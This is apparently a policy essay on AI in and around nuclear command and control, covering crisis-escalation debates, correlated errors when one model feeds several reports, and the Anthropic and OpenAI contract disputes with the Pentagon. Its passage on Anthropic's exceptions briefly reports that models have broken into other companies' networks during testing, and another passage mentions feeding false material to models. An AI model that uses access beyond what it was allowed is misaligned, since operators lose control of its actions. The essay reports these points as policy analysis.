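In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) argue that the danger is overstated. Their best evidence is that past conflicts involving these weapons did not lead to nuclear use. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American B-29 and B-45 bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, while US leaders were making nuclear threats. Moscow could not know what was on board. In 1999 India bombed Pakistani positions with Mirage 2000 aircraft, the mainstay of its nuclear air force, and it used them again in 2002 and 2019. In 1991 the United States and its allies wrecked Iraq's command network, partly with B-52s and cruise missiles that also had nuclear roles. Saddam Hussein had chemical weapons but did not use them.

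Kroenig and Massa also argue that the theory depends on a false choice between using nuclear weapons and losing them. A leader who fears a disarming strike can negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea, put bombers on alert or move mobile missiles. Launching first against a country that can retaliate is nearly always worse than any of these. The leader may not have time to launch first either. A bomber that flies at 1,000 kilometres per hour and appears on radar 100 kilometres away arrives in six minutes, too little time to identify it, tell the leadership, decide and launch.

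They add that entanglement may even make war less likely. Dual-capable missiles give an attacker more targets to destroy in a disarming strike, and an attacker who fears escalation may leave shared equipment alone.

The historical record is weaker evidence than it appears. Most of the episodes involve dual-capable aircraft, whereas Acton's routes mainly begin with attacks on warning and command systems. Iraq did lose its command network, but it had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that no large war between nuclear powers has tested the theory, and that no nuclear-armed state has suffered a comparable blinding attack.

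Conditions have also changed. Acton's 2019 essay lists better conventional weapons for attacking command systems, more dual-use equipment, less spare capacity in the American system since the Cold War, and war plans in all three major powers that include attacks on the enemy's sensors and communications. Acton also thought China might be moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, but two years later Kroenig and Massa found the evidence for such a shift unconvincing.

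The disagreement is partly about steps taken before anyone decides to launch. Kroenig and Massa present submarine deployments, bomber alerts and missile dispersal as safer alternatives to a nuclear strike. Acton and colleagues think the other side could mistake the same measures for preparations to attack. Both views can be right, since a measure that is sensible for the country taking it may still frighten its enemy.

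Kroenig and Massa also assume that leaders judge the odds fairly well. In their example of American bombers flying over the Korean peninsula, Kim Jong Un would see that the flight was unlikely to be the start of an attack and that launching first invites destruction. That is a good reason to expect restraint, but it would be a weaker one if Kim's intelligence staff had told him an attack was probably under way.

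### AI outside the nuclear system

According to Mishra and Reiner, the AI already inside nuclear command, control and communications is narrow. It includes rule-based programs that identify missile launches and models that predict equipment failures. Planners have preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow and predict. Shanahan argues that a rule covering only the official nuclear network would miss the much larger set of systems around it, through which AI is most likely to affect a nuclear decision.

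An example illustrates his argument. An image model in a conventional intelligence unit labels a vehicle. An analyst asks a language model to summarize the day's labels, and a planning staff uses the summary to describe the enemy's position. A nuclear planner then draws on that description. People handle the material at every stage, and nobody has put AI into the nuclear system, but the planner's view of the enemy now depends on two models. The leaders the planner advises may not know that either model was used.

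A small mistake at the start can grow as each stage treats the previous one's output as fact. Shanahan expects time pressure in a crisis to make this worse, because people under stress are more likely to trust a machine. Enemies could exploit this weakness by feeding false material to the models, or by using language models to produce disinformation aimed at the indicators that warning staff watch.

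He also describes a more direct effect. AI that reliably finds mobile launchers or submerged submarines could make a country doubt that it could retaliate after a first strike. This is the crisis instability Acton describes, but it arises without an attack on any radar. Such AI might belong entirely to a conventional programme. SIPRI, in a June 2025 paper on AI in non-nuclear forces, adds that AI may lead both its user and the adversary to expect conventional operations against shared systems to succeed, increasing the risks of entanglement.

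Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that language models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his judgment about reliability may already be out of date. His other concern was that leaders don't know where AI has shaped their information. Better models would not fix this and could make it worse, because people have less reason to check a system that is usually right.

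AI could also make warnings more accurate. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or detect a faulty sensor from unusual readings. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so a ban on all AI near the warning system would give up substantial benefits.

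### Two reports with one error

Many staffs can use the same general-purpose model, and its mistakes may then appear in reports that look independent.

Suppose that, in the missile-brigade example, another unit asks the same model to summarise intercepted radio messages about the brigade, and the model drops a qualification, just as it dropped "possible" from the first page. At noon the nuclear advisers read in two pages, from different units and based on different kinds of evidence, that a warhead vehicle has left the base. They will probably feel much surer than they would with one page.

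Suppose that, on a night when no warhead vehicle has left, each of the two reports has a 5% chance of wrongly stating that one has. If the errors are independent, the chance that both reports are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. If the reports always make the same error together, the chance is 5%, which is twenty times as high.

The advisers want to know how likely it is that a vehicle has really left when both reports indicate a departure. Suppose a vehicle leaves on 100 of 10,000 nights, and both reports always detect it. The middle row of the table shows the case where a shared fault makes both reports wrong on 1% of the 9,900 nights when no vehicle leaves, while their other errors are independent.

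| How the errors are related | Both reports wrong on a quiet night | False double reports in 9,900 quiet nights | Chance that a vehicle has really left when both reports say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25% | about 25 | 80% |
| About a fifth shared | 1.2% | about 115 | 47% |
| Fully shared | 5% | 495 | 17% |

If the two reports share all their errors, the second adds nothing, because one report alone would also give 17%. Advisers who assumed the reports were independent would believe the chance was 80%. A common fault on only 1% of nights is enough to bring the chance from 80% to below half.

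These numbers are invented to show the effect. Two summaries of different raw material would seldom share every error, so a real case would probably fall between the top and bottom rows. Using models from two companies would help only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and the companies train on much of the same public text.

Human analysts share errors too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US agencies believed that Iraq had mobile biological-weapons laboratories almost entirely because of one informant, code-named Curveball. Investigators could eventually trace that claim to him. When many offices use one model every day, the common source is harder to notice, because each office starts from its own evidence and gets a differently worded answer.

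The designers of the missile-warning system guarded against this kind of problem with *dual phenomenology*, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars later detect the missile itself. Sun glare can produce an infrared signal like that of a launch, but it does not produce a radar track.

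The 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses distinguishes this from *stereo coverage*, in which two infrared satellites view the same launch from different angles. Stereo coverage helps locate and identify the missile, but both satellites still depend on infrared. The system also sends each message over more than one communications path and deletes the duplicates, so the warning centre processes it only once. Such a filter would not recognise the same model's mistake repeated in two differently worded reports.

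If a single model combined the infrared and radar data, or summarised both for the same officer, an error in the model could defeat the purpose of having two kinds of sensor. Combining data is already common. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a program at NORAD, the US-Canadian air-defence command, that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture and has helped operators assess threats faster. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants AI that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections analysts might miss.

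Such tools need not weaken the check on nuclear warnings. They would if officers stopped looking at the infrared and radar readings separately, but a rule could require that both readings remain available without passing through the same model.

### What the remedies would cost

At a minimum, Shanahan wants US national-security leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or images, in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. This would take little effort, because software on a classified network could label its own output. But the requirement could apply too late. At six in the morning, the page about the missile brigade supports a conventional mission, so a rule limited to nuclear assessments would not require a label, and by noon nobody may remember how the page was produced. The label would have to be added when the model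 writes the page and stay attached as people copy from it.

A label that names the model and lists the underlying reports would be more useful than one that reads only "AI-generated." AI is already in everyday use across the Pentagon, so the shorter label would soon give readers very little information. With the fuller label, the nuclear advisers could see that their two pages came from one model and ask for the radar analyst's original wording.

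Another remedy is the *fail-safe review*, a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of whether nuclear and related systems are safe against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026), in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that take account of AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgment remains central, but AI may undermine all three assumptions.

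Reviewers would need access to some of a government's most secret systems and knowledge of both nuclear operations and advanced AI. Few people have that combination. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models. Periodic reviews may also be too slow. Palantir's Maven work moved to new language models within months, and reviewers who had examined the old model would have learned little about its replacements.

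The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, proposes testing AI before it enters the nuclear system. Several US defence and nuclear agencies would write a common method, and the Pentagon's digital and AI office would apply it with Strategic Command. Testers would measure how often a model invents information, using realistic and probably secret data. They would observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the software.

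The method would set stricter requirements where failure could lead to escalation. Early warning and decision support carry much more operational risk than modelling how warheads age, though a leak from that modelling could still reveal weapons data. Testing under such conditions would be expensive, but would cost little compared with modernising US nuclear forces, which the Federation puts at $1.7 trillion or more over 30 years.

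The proposal covers nuclear command and warhead upkeep, so it would not reach the conventional staff's page about the missile brigade. It also appears to assess one system at a time. Such tests could find the 5% error rate in the example above, but they would miss the share of errors common to two reports unless testers also compared outputs that the same advisers are likely to read together.

Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, goes further and proposes thresholds beyond which AI should not be used. An assessor would consider the model's strengths and faults, its place in or near the nuclear system, and how much human control and backup there is. The guiding principle is that an AI failure must never have catastrophic consequences. An image model that feeds early warning without an independent check would be very risky. The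 same model might be beneficial if it were one of several sources and engineers had largely fixed its tendency to detect things that are not there and its vulnerability to cyberattack.

The most drastic remedy is to separate nuclear from conventional equipment. Acton and colleagues doubt this will happen soon, because China may value the protection that mixing gives its conventional missiles and Russia would struggle to afford separation. Kroenig and Massa calculate that if the United States gave up dual-capable weapons, it would have to eliminate, convert or hold back most of its strategic bombers, fighters and cruise missiles. Similarly, the Pentagon could give nuclear staffs their own AI model, but that would use computing power the department lacks, and documents written with other models would still reach those staffs.

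### Whether such a rule can be a bright line

One objection is that a rule covering everything that feeds a nuclear decision has no clear edge. Weather forecasts, newspaper reports and fuel deliveries can all affect what leaders believe about an enemy. Shanahan points out that official descriptions omit many feeder systems, which supports the objection because officials cannot apply a ban to systems that nobody has listed. To write the list, they would have to decide case by case which connections matter, and that is a standard rather than a bright line. Saltini concedes as much about thresholds, calling the assessment behind them "exceptionally nuanced".

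A rule could instead depend on the type of technology. Saltini distinguishes rule-based programs, used in nuclear systems since the Cold War, from basic machine learning and from deep learning, the technique behind language models. A ban on everything except rule-based programs would be fairly easy to check, but it would exclude the software that Northrop Grumman was developing to remove false missile tracks. A ban on language models alone would allow that software, but also an image model that mistakes a fuel truck for a warhead vehicle.

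A more promising approach is to apply the rule where information reaches the people who advise on nuclear use. The rule could bar any written assessment from going to them without a record of any model that helped write it and of the evidence behind it. Officials would not have to map every system that might contribute. The duty officer would only have to check whether the record was attached, which is close to a bright line. A second rule could bar officials from counting two reports written with the same model as independent confirmation of each other. Dual phenomenology already works somewhat like this. It requires two kinds of sensor to detect the missile, and officers don't have to judge everything that influenced either reading.

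This rule would probably have caught the missing word at noon, because the advisers could have gone back to the radar report. Deciding whether the evidence is good enough would still take judgment. The rule would also miss beliefs that leaders form over weeks from briefings, conversations and the news, and an analyst could evade it by retyping a model's summary. It suits a crisis that lasts for days better than an attack already under way, when leaders may have only minutes and nobody will have time to read a record of sources.

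Other governments could not easily check whether Washington kept such records, and a published map of where AI sits in the warning system would help an enemy choose targets. These are serious weaknesses in a treaty, but they matter less for a domestic rule, because a government that keeps good records reduces its own leaders' mistakes whether or not its rivals do the same. Acton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about entanglement in general. They consider unilateral steps the only realistic place to start because relations between the major powers are so poor.

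## The view that AI developers should forbid certain military uses

The rules discussed so far come from governments, but the company that built the model in the missile-brigade example could also refuse to supply it for certain jobs. Developers usually set such limits in a usage policy, the terms under which customers may use a model. Anthropic has gone furthest, and because it ended up in court with the Pentagon, its filings and emails give the fullest statement of the argument for such limits. OpenAI accepted broader terms and then published part of its contract, so readers can compare the two companies' wording.

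### What developers know about their models

During training and testing, a developer sees a model fail in ways that a customer may not encounter until much later. In a January 2026 email, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's Emil Michael that the limits he proposed came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave" and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations. The email is among the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

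The Pentagon accepts part of this argument. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) describes contracts worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The companies agreed to forecast the risks of their own models so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise". The disagreement is over whether a developer that knows of a fault may only warn the customer or may also forbid the use. Medicine mostly relies on warnings. A drug company has to list side effects, but a doctor may still prescribe the drug for a condition that regulators never approved it for.

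The developer's advantage is also smaller than it first seems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model themselves before approving it, and compare its answers with those of people. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the developers' risk forecasts have been based on little evidence and skewed towards risks that suit the companies. She prefers independent assessments. Her objection seems to apply more strongly to a developer's reassurances than to a refusal that loses it a large customer, although Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for public relations.

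The other half of the case is that the law has not kept up with AI. Congress wrote the rules on surveillance when nobody could read millions of people's records at once. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who consulted a specialist in national-security law, points out that an agency may buy Americans' data from companies and analyse most of it freely. Until recently the labour needed to read it protected most people, and AI removes that protection. The law restricts weapons even less. Warren (2026), a US senator writing to the defence secretary, notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. A developer that waits for Congress would therefore supply its model for uses that legislators have never considered.

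### Anthropic's two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 under a usage policy with an addendum for government. By January 2026 these terms allowed more than the commercial policy did, including analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The court's account does not list the restrictions Anthropic agreed to drop.

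In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supports using AI for foreign intelligence but calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He cites records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, which the government can buy without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a model can automatically combine them into a picture of each person's life, across the whole population. In his emails to the Pentagon, he added the technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

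Amodei's objections to fully autonomous weapons are mostly about reliability. Current models make mistakes, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that an error in such a weapon could contribute to the deaths of American troops or civilians. Amodei also doubts that these weapons could exercise the judgment that trained soldiers show. But he grants that they may prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. By his account, the Pentagon did not accept.

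Better models weaken the reliability argument for the weapons exception but strengthen the argument for the surveillance exception, because they can infer more from the same records. Amodei's statement sets no test for when a model would be reliable enough for weapons, so it is hard to say when the first argument would stop applying. Models have improved a great deal since February 2026, but a more capable model is not always more dependable. The Intercept notes that models have also broken into other companies' networks during testing.

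Astral Codex Ten adds a political reason that would apply however reliable AI became. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on protesters or join a coup, and the fear of refusal restrains leaders. An army of machines that always obeyed would remove this check.

Neither exception is a bright line. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He accepts partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. Suppose an officer watches drones choose their targets and can call the drones off at any moment. Under Directive 3000.09, the drones are autonomous, but a human is still in the loop in some sense, so Anthropic might permit them. If the drones lose radio contact and keep choosing targets, Amodei's definition clearly covers them.

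The brief uses broader language, describing a policy that prohibited using Claude "in connection with" lethal autonomous warfare. That phrase could cover an intelligence summary that planners use to decide where to send drones. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, criticised Anthropic's term "fully autonomous weapons" as imprecise and argued that no such weapon yet exists. The criticism of the term is fair, but The Intercept cites a *New York Times* report from August 2026 on drones that already operate fully autonomously.

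Anthropic says that its exceptions would give it no say in military operations. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, describes them as limits on "high-level usage areas", which a customer accepts in advance. The Pentagon saw them as a veto, and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused its final demand. The two sides are still fighting over the label in court.

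### How other developers loosened their rules

Most of Anthropic's competitors, by contrast, had loosened their restrictions on military use. OpenAI's public terms banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase. Google promised in 2018, after staff protested against its work on Project Maven, not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools, but it withdrew the promise in February 2025. Meta's licence for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, forbade military and nuclear uses. In November 2024 the company allowed US national-security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and it later extended this permission to some American allies.

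| Developer | Earlier rule | What it allows the US military now |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use | All lawful purposes on classified networks, subject to the clauses below |
| Google | No weapons, no surveillance outside accepted norms | "Lawful operational use" on classified networks |
| Meta | No military or nuclear use of Llama | Use of Llama by national-security agencies and contractors |
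| Anthropic | Government addendum with several restrictions | Everything lawful except its two exceptions, on the terms it last offered |

Meta was not among the eight companies that signed up for classified networks in May 2026. Google was, but it has not published its terms, so outsiders cannot compare them with OpenAI's. According to The Intercept, the documents the government has released on Google and xAI contain no section on oversight of the system.

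These changes expose the main weakness of leaving the limits to developers. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*, reports that OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" before Anthropic's deadline passed. Palantir then moved its Maven work to other suppliers. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of some uses but did not necessarily prevent those uses. The Internet Governance Project, which thinks companies should have a larger role in governing AI, concludes that they need laws to protect them when they refuse and to make giving way less attractive to rivals. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and judges it profoundly inadequate.

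Limits would hold better if every developer had the same ones. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed in court in support of Anthropic, and OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies. Common terms would only be as strong as their wording, however, and the public can read only OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's clauses, phrase by phrase

OpenAI has announced three "red lines" that flatly prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. But the contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and extended on 2 March, attaches conditions to these prohibitions.

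The first sentence lets the Pentagon use the model for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, an analysis for the research lab Answer.AI, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) find that these conditions add little to the permission. The Pentagon decides what its operations require. No well-established protocols exist yet for this kind of AI, and the Pentagon would probably write them itself.

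The second sentence bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

When a rule requires human control of each strike, the words *independently direct* still let the model steer a group of drones and propose targets if an operator approves each one. The Pentagon is then just within its rights, because the model directs the drones but not independently. If the model also approves the strikes, the Pentagon has broken the contract. The sentence sets no minimum for what the operator has to do, so an officer who approves forty targets in a minute may satisfy it.

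The phrase *requires human control* matters more. Suppose a commander sends drones into a marked area for two hours and the model chooses what they attack. Senior officials have reviewed the weapon and decided that choosing the area and the time is an appropriate level of human judgment. No rule requires control of each strike, so the Pentagon may use the model this way. If the officials' approval instead required an operator to confirm every target, the contract would forbid the model to attack without confirmation. The two missions would look the same to an observer on the ground and differ only in the approval, which the Pentagon writes and can change.

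The word "control" is also a problem because Directive 3000.09 mentions only *judgment*. A lawyer who read the contract literally could argue that it never requires human control, and the sentence would then have almost no effect unless some other rule applied.

The same sentence bars the model from taking over "other high-stakes decisions" that need a human's approval "under the same authorities". OpenAI's red line is wider because it applies whether or not an existing rule requires that approval. According to a third sentence, the 25 January 2023 version of the directive requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before use.

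The February text forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons, a legal category that covers citizens and permanent residents. This would rule out an agency having the model watch all Americans' messages indefinitely for no stated purpose, but would allow it to search private records for people who had contacted a suspected foreign spy, under written rules on what to keep. Most real proposals would come with some constraint, and the text does not specify how tight the constraint has to be. A programme that scanned everybody's messages for a single topic could arguably count as constrained. Astral Codex Ten describes another possibility, in which a model goes through purchased data to score each citizen's presumed loyalty. Data on sale might not count as private, in which case the ban would not cover it.

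OpenAI and the Pentagon addressed part of this on 2 March by adding a provision that the model "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons. The ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which appears to rule out the loyalty score. According to the Internet Governance Project, the Pentagon had just refused Anthropic's request for a ban on bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information. OpenAI's wording is close to Anthropic's, but it depends on what the user intends.

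The word *intentionally* limits the ban to deliberate surveillance of Americans. A regional command looking for a terrorist group could probably still copy traffic from a foreign network and have the model summarise all of it, including messages from thousands of Americans, because it did not set out to watch them. An analyst who has the model follow named protesters through location data that the government has bought would violate the ban. The hardest case is a later search of the copied traffic for one American by name. Astral Codex Ten explains that US law often allows such a search. The new text would seem to forbid it because the search is deliberate, which would make the contract stricter than the law. But the ban opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon could argue that it prohibits only what is already illegal.

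OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon promised not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the service without a new agreement, but the two clauses OpenAI published do not include this promise. The final sentence of the February text restates the limits that the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 places on the army's role in domestic policing.

The full contract may be stronger than the published parts. The Intercept obtained an amendment dated 27 February in which the government had blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight". OpenAI also runs software around the model, which it calls a safety stack, and says it has full discretion over it. If that discretion includes the right to block lawful uses, it could make the red lines firmer than the clauses do. But *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle,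 2026) reports on a version of the contract that asks for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. In September 2026 an OpenAI spokesman repeated that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines.

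### Whether a contract can hold today's rules in place

Because so much depends on the Pentagon's own policies, it matters which version of them the contract refers to. OpenAI says its contract cites the laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the military must therefore keep to current standards even if the government later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national-security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

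Howard and Versweyveld argue that an American court would read the words differently. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had given a couple free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress later banned free passes, and the Supreme Court ruled that the couple could not enforce the agreement. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), some savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable" laws and regulations, which the Court took to include laws that Congress passed afterwards. Parties that don't want later changes in the law to affect their contract can write an explicit *freezing clause*, which is found mainly in international investment agreements. OpenAI has published no such clause, and Howard and Versweyveld doubt that one would bind the US government. They also quote Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who points out that the Pentagon can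 change its own policies whenever it wants.

They are probably right about "all lawful purposes", but their cases prove less than the title of their article suggests. In *Mottley*, the law became stricter and overrode a private promise, whereas the worry about OpenAI's contract is that the rules will become looser. If Congress permits something, the Pentagon can still promise a supplier not to do it, just as a tenant can promise not to smoke in a flat where smoking is legal. Anthropic's exceptions are promises of that kind. In *Winstar*, the Court held that the government had broken its contracts with the savings banks and was liable for damages. A contract cannot stop the law from changing, but it can limit what the customer does with a product, provided that it states the limit itself and does not just refer to the law.

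OpenAI's best evidence that the 2023 version of the directive will keep applying is the sentence that cites it by date. Howard and Versweyveld call that sentence a mere statement of fact. That seems too quick, since a party that names a dated version usually means that version. But the sentence covers only testing. Even if a court held the Pentagon to the whole 2023 version, that version allows autonomous weapons after review, so the Pentagon would not need to change the directive to use the model in one.

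### The missile brigade under both sets of terms

Neither company's terms mention anything like the missile-brigade example. Their surveillance limits do not apply, because the soldiers and launchers are foreign. The table shows how the other limits apply, assuming that the same model does each job.

| What the model does | Anthropic's exceptions | OpenAI's published clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the page for the targeting staff at six | Allowed | Allowed |
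| Ranks the six launchers, and an officer orders the strikes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Directs drones that search a forest and choose launchers, out of contact with any person | Forbidden | Allowed, unless a rule requires human control |
| Informs the nuclear advisers at noon | Allowed | Allowed |
| Decides by itself to launch a nuclear weapon | Probably forbidden, as lethal autonomous warfare | Forbidden, if a law or Pentagon policy requires human approval |
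| Formats and sends the order after the president has decided | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic's terms are stricter about the drones. OpenAI's wording fits the launch decision better, because "high-stakes decisions" plainly include it, whereas Anthropic's exception is about weapons that pick targets. But OpenAI's protection depends on rules outside the contract. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review probably counts as department policy, but a later review could drop its commitment to keep a human in the loop. If "direct" in the last row means only passing on a person's decision, a model could transmit the launch order without breaching either set of terms.

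Both companies allow the use at noon, when the missing word "possible" matters most. They treat intelligence analysis as ordinary work, and Amodei lists it among the things Anthropic is proud to support.

Neither Anthropic's two exceptions nor OpenAI's published clauses include a rule on nuclear command and control, and no other developer is known to have published one. Meta's old ban on nuclear applications of Llama came closest, but it did not distinguish reactors from launch orders, and Meta has since made Llama available to the department that runs the US nuclear forces. Developers commonly forbid customers from using their models to *build* nuclear weapons. This protects against terrorists and new nuclear states, but it does not cover command and control by a government that already has an arsenal.

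Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in December 2025 Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical attack on the United States with hypersonic missiles that Anthropic's models could help to stop, and was outraged by his answer. According to a defence official, Amodei told the Pentagon to call and "we'd work it out". In We Got This Covered's *Pentagon accuses Anthropic CEO of a ‘God Complex’*, Anthropic calls this account "patently false" and says it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

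Anthropic's permission for missile defence is hard to confine. An interceptor that fires without waiting for a person is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but it may not count as "lethal" if it destroys an unmanned missile, which could explain why Anthropic was willing to allow it. Missile defence also shares sensors with nuclear warning. If Claude helped to sort data from those sensors for the interceptors, a use Anthropic would have allowed, it could produce a false track that also reached the officers who advise the president.

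## The view that military users should be bound by law alone

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued an AI strategy memorandum telling officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. A developer that signs such a contract can still warn that its model handles some task badly, but it cannot forbid the task.

Supporters of this view accept legal limits on military AI but object to further limits written by companies. The Constitution, acts of Congress and the law of armed conflict would still bind the Pentagon, which also has its own policies, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

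### One rule for every model

The argument is stronger for a general-purpose model than for ordinary equipment. The maker and buyer of a radar classifier can agree at the start what it is for, whereas users can give a general-purpose model a different task with each prompt. In May 2026 eight companies agreed to supply AI for classified networks. If each had set its own list of forbidden missions, an analyst using Maven would have to know which company's model was answering, and what that company's terms said, before typing a question. The rules would also change whenever Palantir changed supplier.

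Other military suppliers do not write lists of prohibited uses. The company that builds a fighter jet does not tell the air force what to bomb. But the comparison is imperfect, because the jet's maker built it to the Pentagon's specification and tested it for combat, whereas Anthropic trained Claude mainly for the public and believes it is unfit for autonomous warfare.

Supporters also argue that decisions about the use of force should rest with people the public can hold accountable. Hegseth wrote on 27 February that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, Congress can withhold money, and a court-martial can try an officer, but none of them can remove a chief executive who refuses to support a mission. Anthropic accepts much of this argument, since Amodei has said that the Pentagon, not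 private companies, makes military decisions.

People who support Anthropic's two limits may not support the limits other suppliers would set. In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with drone boats that relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused an emergency request to extend coverage there, so one businessman in effect decided whether an ally's operation could go ahead. He later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

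The Starlink case shows that a supplier's veto is a real possibility, but Musk had more control than Anthropic does. SpaceX ran the service and could decide hour by hour where it worked. Anthropic hands over a finished model and cannot see, change or shut it off once it is running on a classified network.

The last part of the Pentagon's case is that a supplier's restrictions create uncertainty during operations. An officer with ten minutes to act cannot negotiate over whether Anthropic's ban on uses "in connection with" lethal autonomous warfare covers the report on the screen. This uncertainty is central to Thayer's argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier of mission-critical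 AI keeps control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure the AI will be available.

The law is often just as vague. An officer has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, or what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is. But the officer can act on the answer of their own lawyer. Pentagon lawyers could interpret a supplier's contract in the same way, and if the company disagreed, it could sue after the operation was over. The company's restrictions would stop an operation midway only if officers felt they had to ask the company first, or if the model refused the task.

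### The disputed call in December 2025

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, gave an example of the first problem. In a four-page memorandum of 2 March 2026, he accused the company of seeking an "operational veto" and of claiming "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Three weeks later he explained in a court declaration that the accusation referred to a contract meeting on 4 December 2025 where, according to him, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's red lines.

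Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Michael's memorandum gave no basis for this claim. She found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict the chain of operational decisions except through its usage policy. In her account, the supposed approval role was only Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions to that policy.

Both descriptions can be accurate. To Anthropic, the call would have loosened a rule, because the use was otherwise forbidden. To a commander, an exception that depends on someone in San Francisco answering a call is close to useless, since a missile fired from a submarine offshore can arrive in roughly ten minutes. The press accounts of Amodei's disputed answer about hypersonic missiles also date from December and probably describe the same meeting. If Anthropic had already agreed to allow missile defence, as it says,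 nobody would have needed to call. Judge Lin did not decide whose account was right.

A fairly simple solution was to write the exceptions down in advance. The Pentagon already does this in Directive 3000.09, which exempts supervised base and ship defences from senior review, and Anthropic could have adopted the same category. So even if Michael's account is right in every detail, the meeting shows that a limit the supplier waives by telephone is badly designed, not that suppliers should set no limits.

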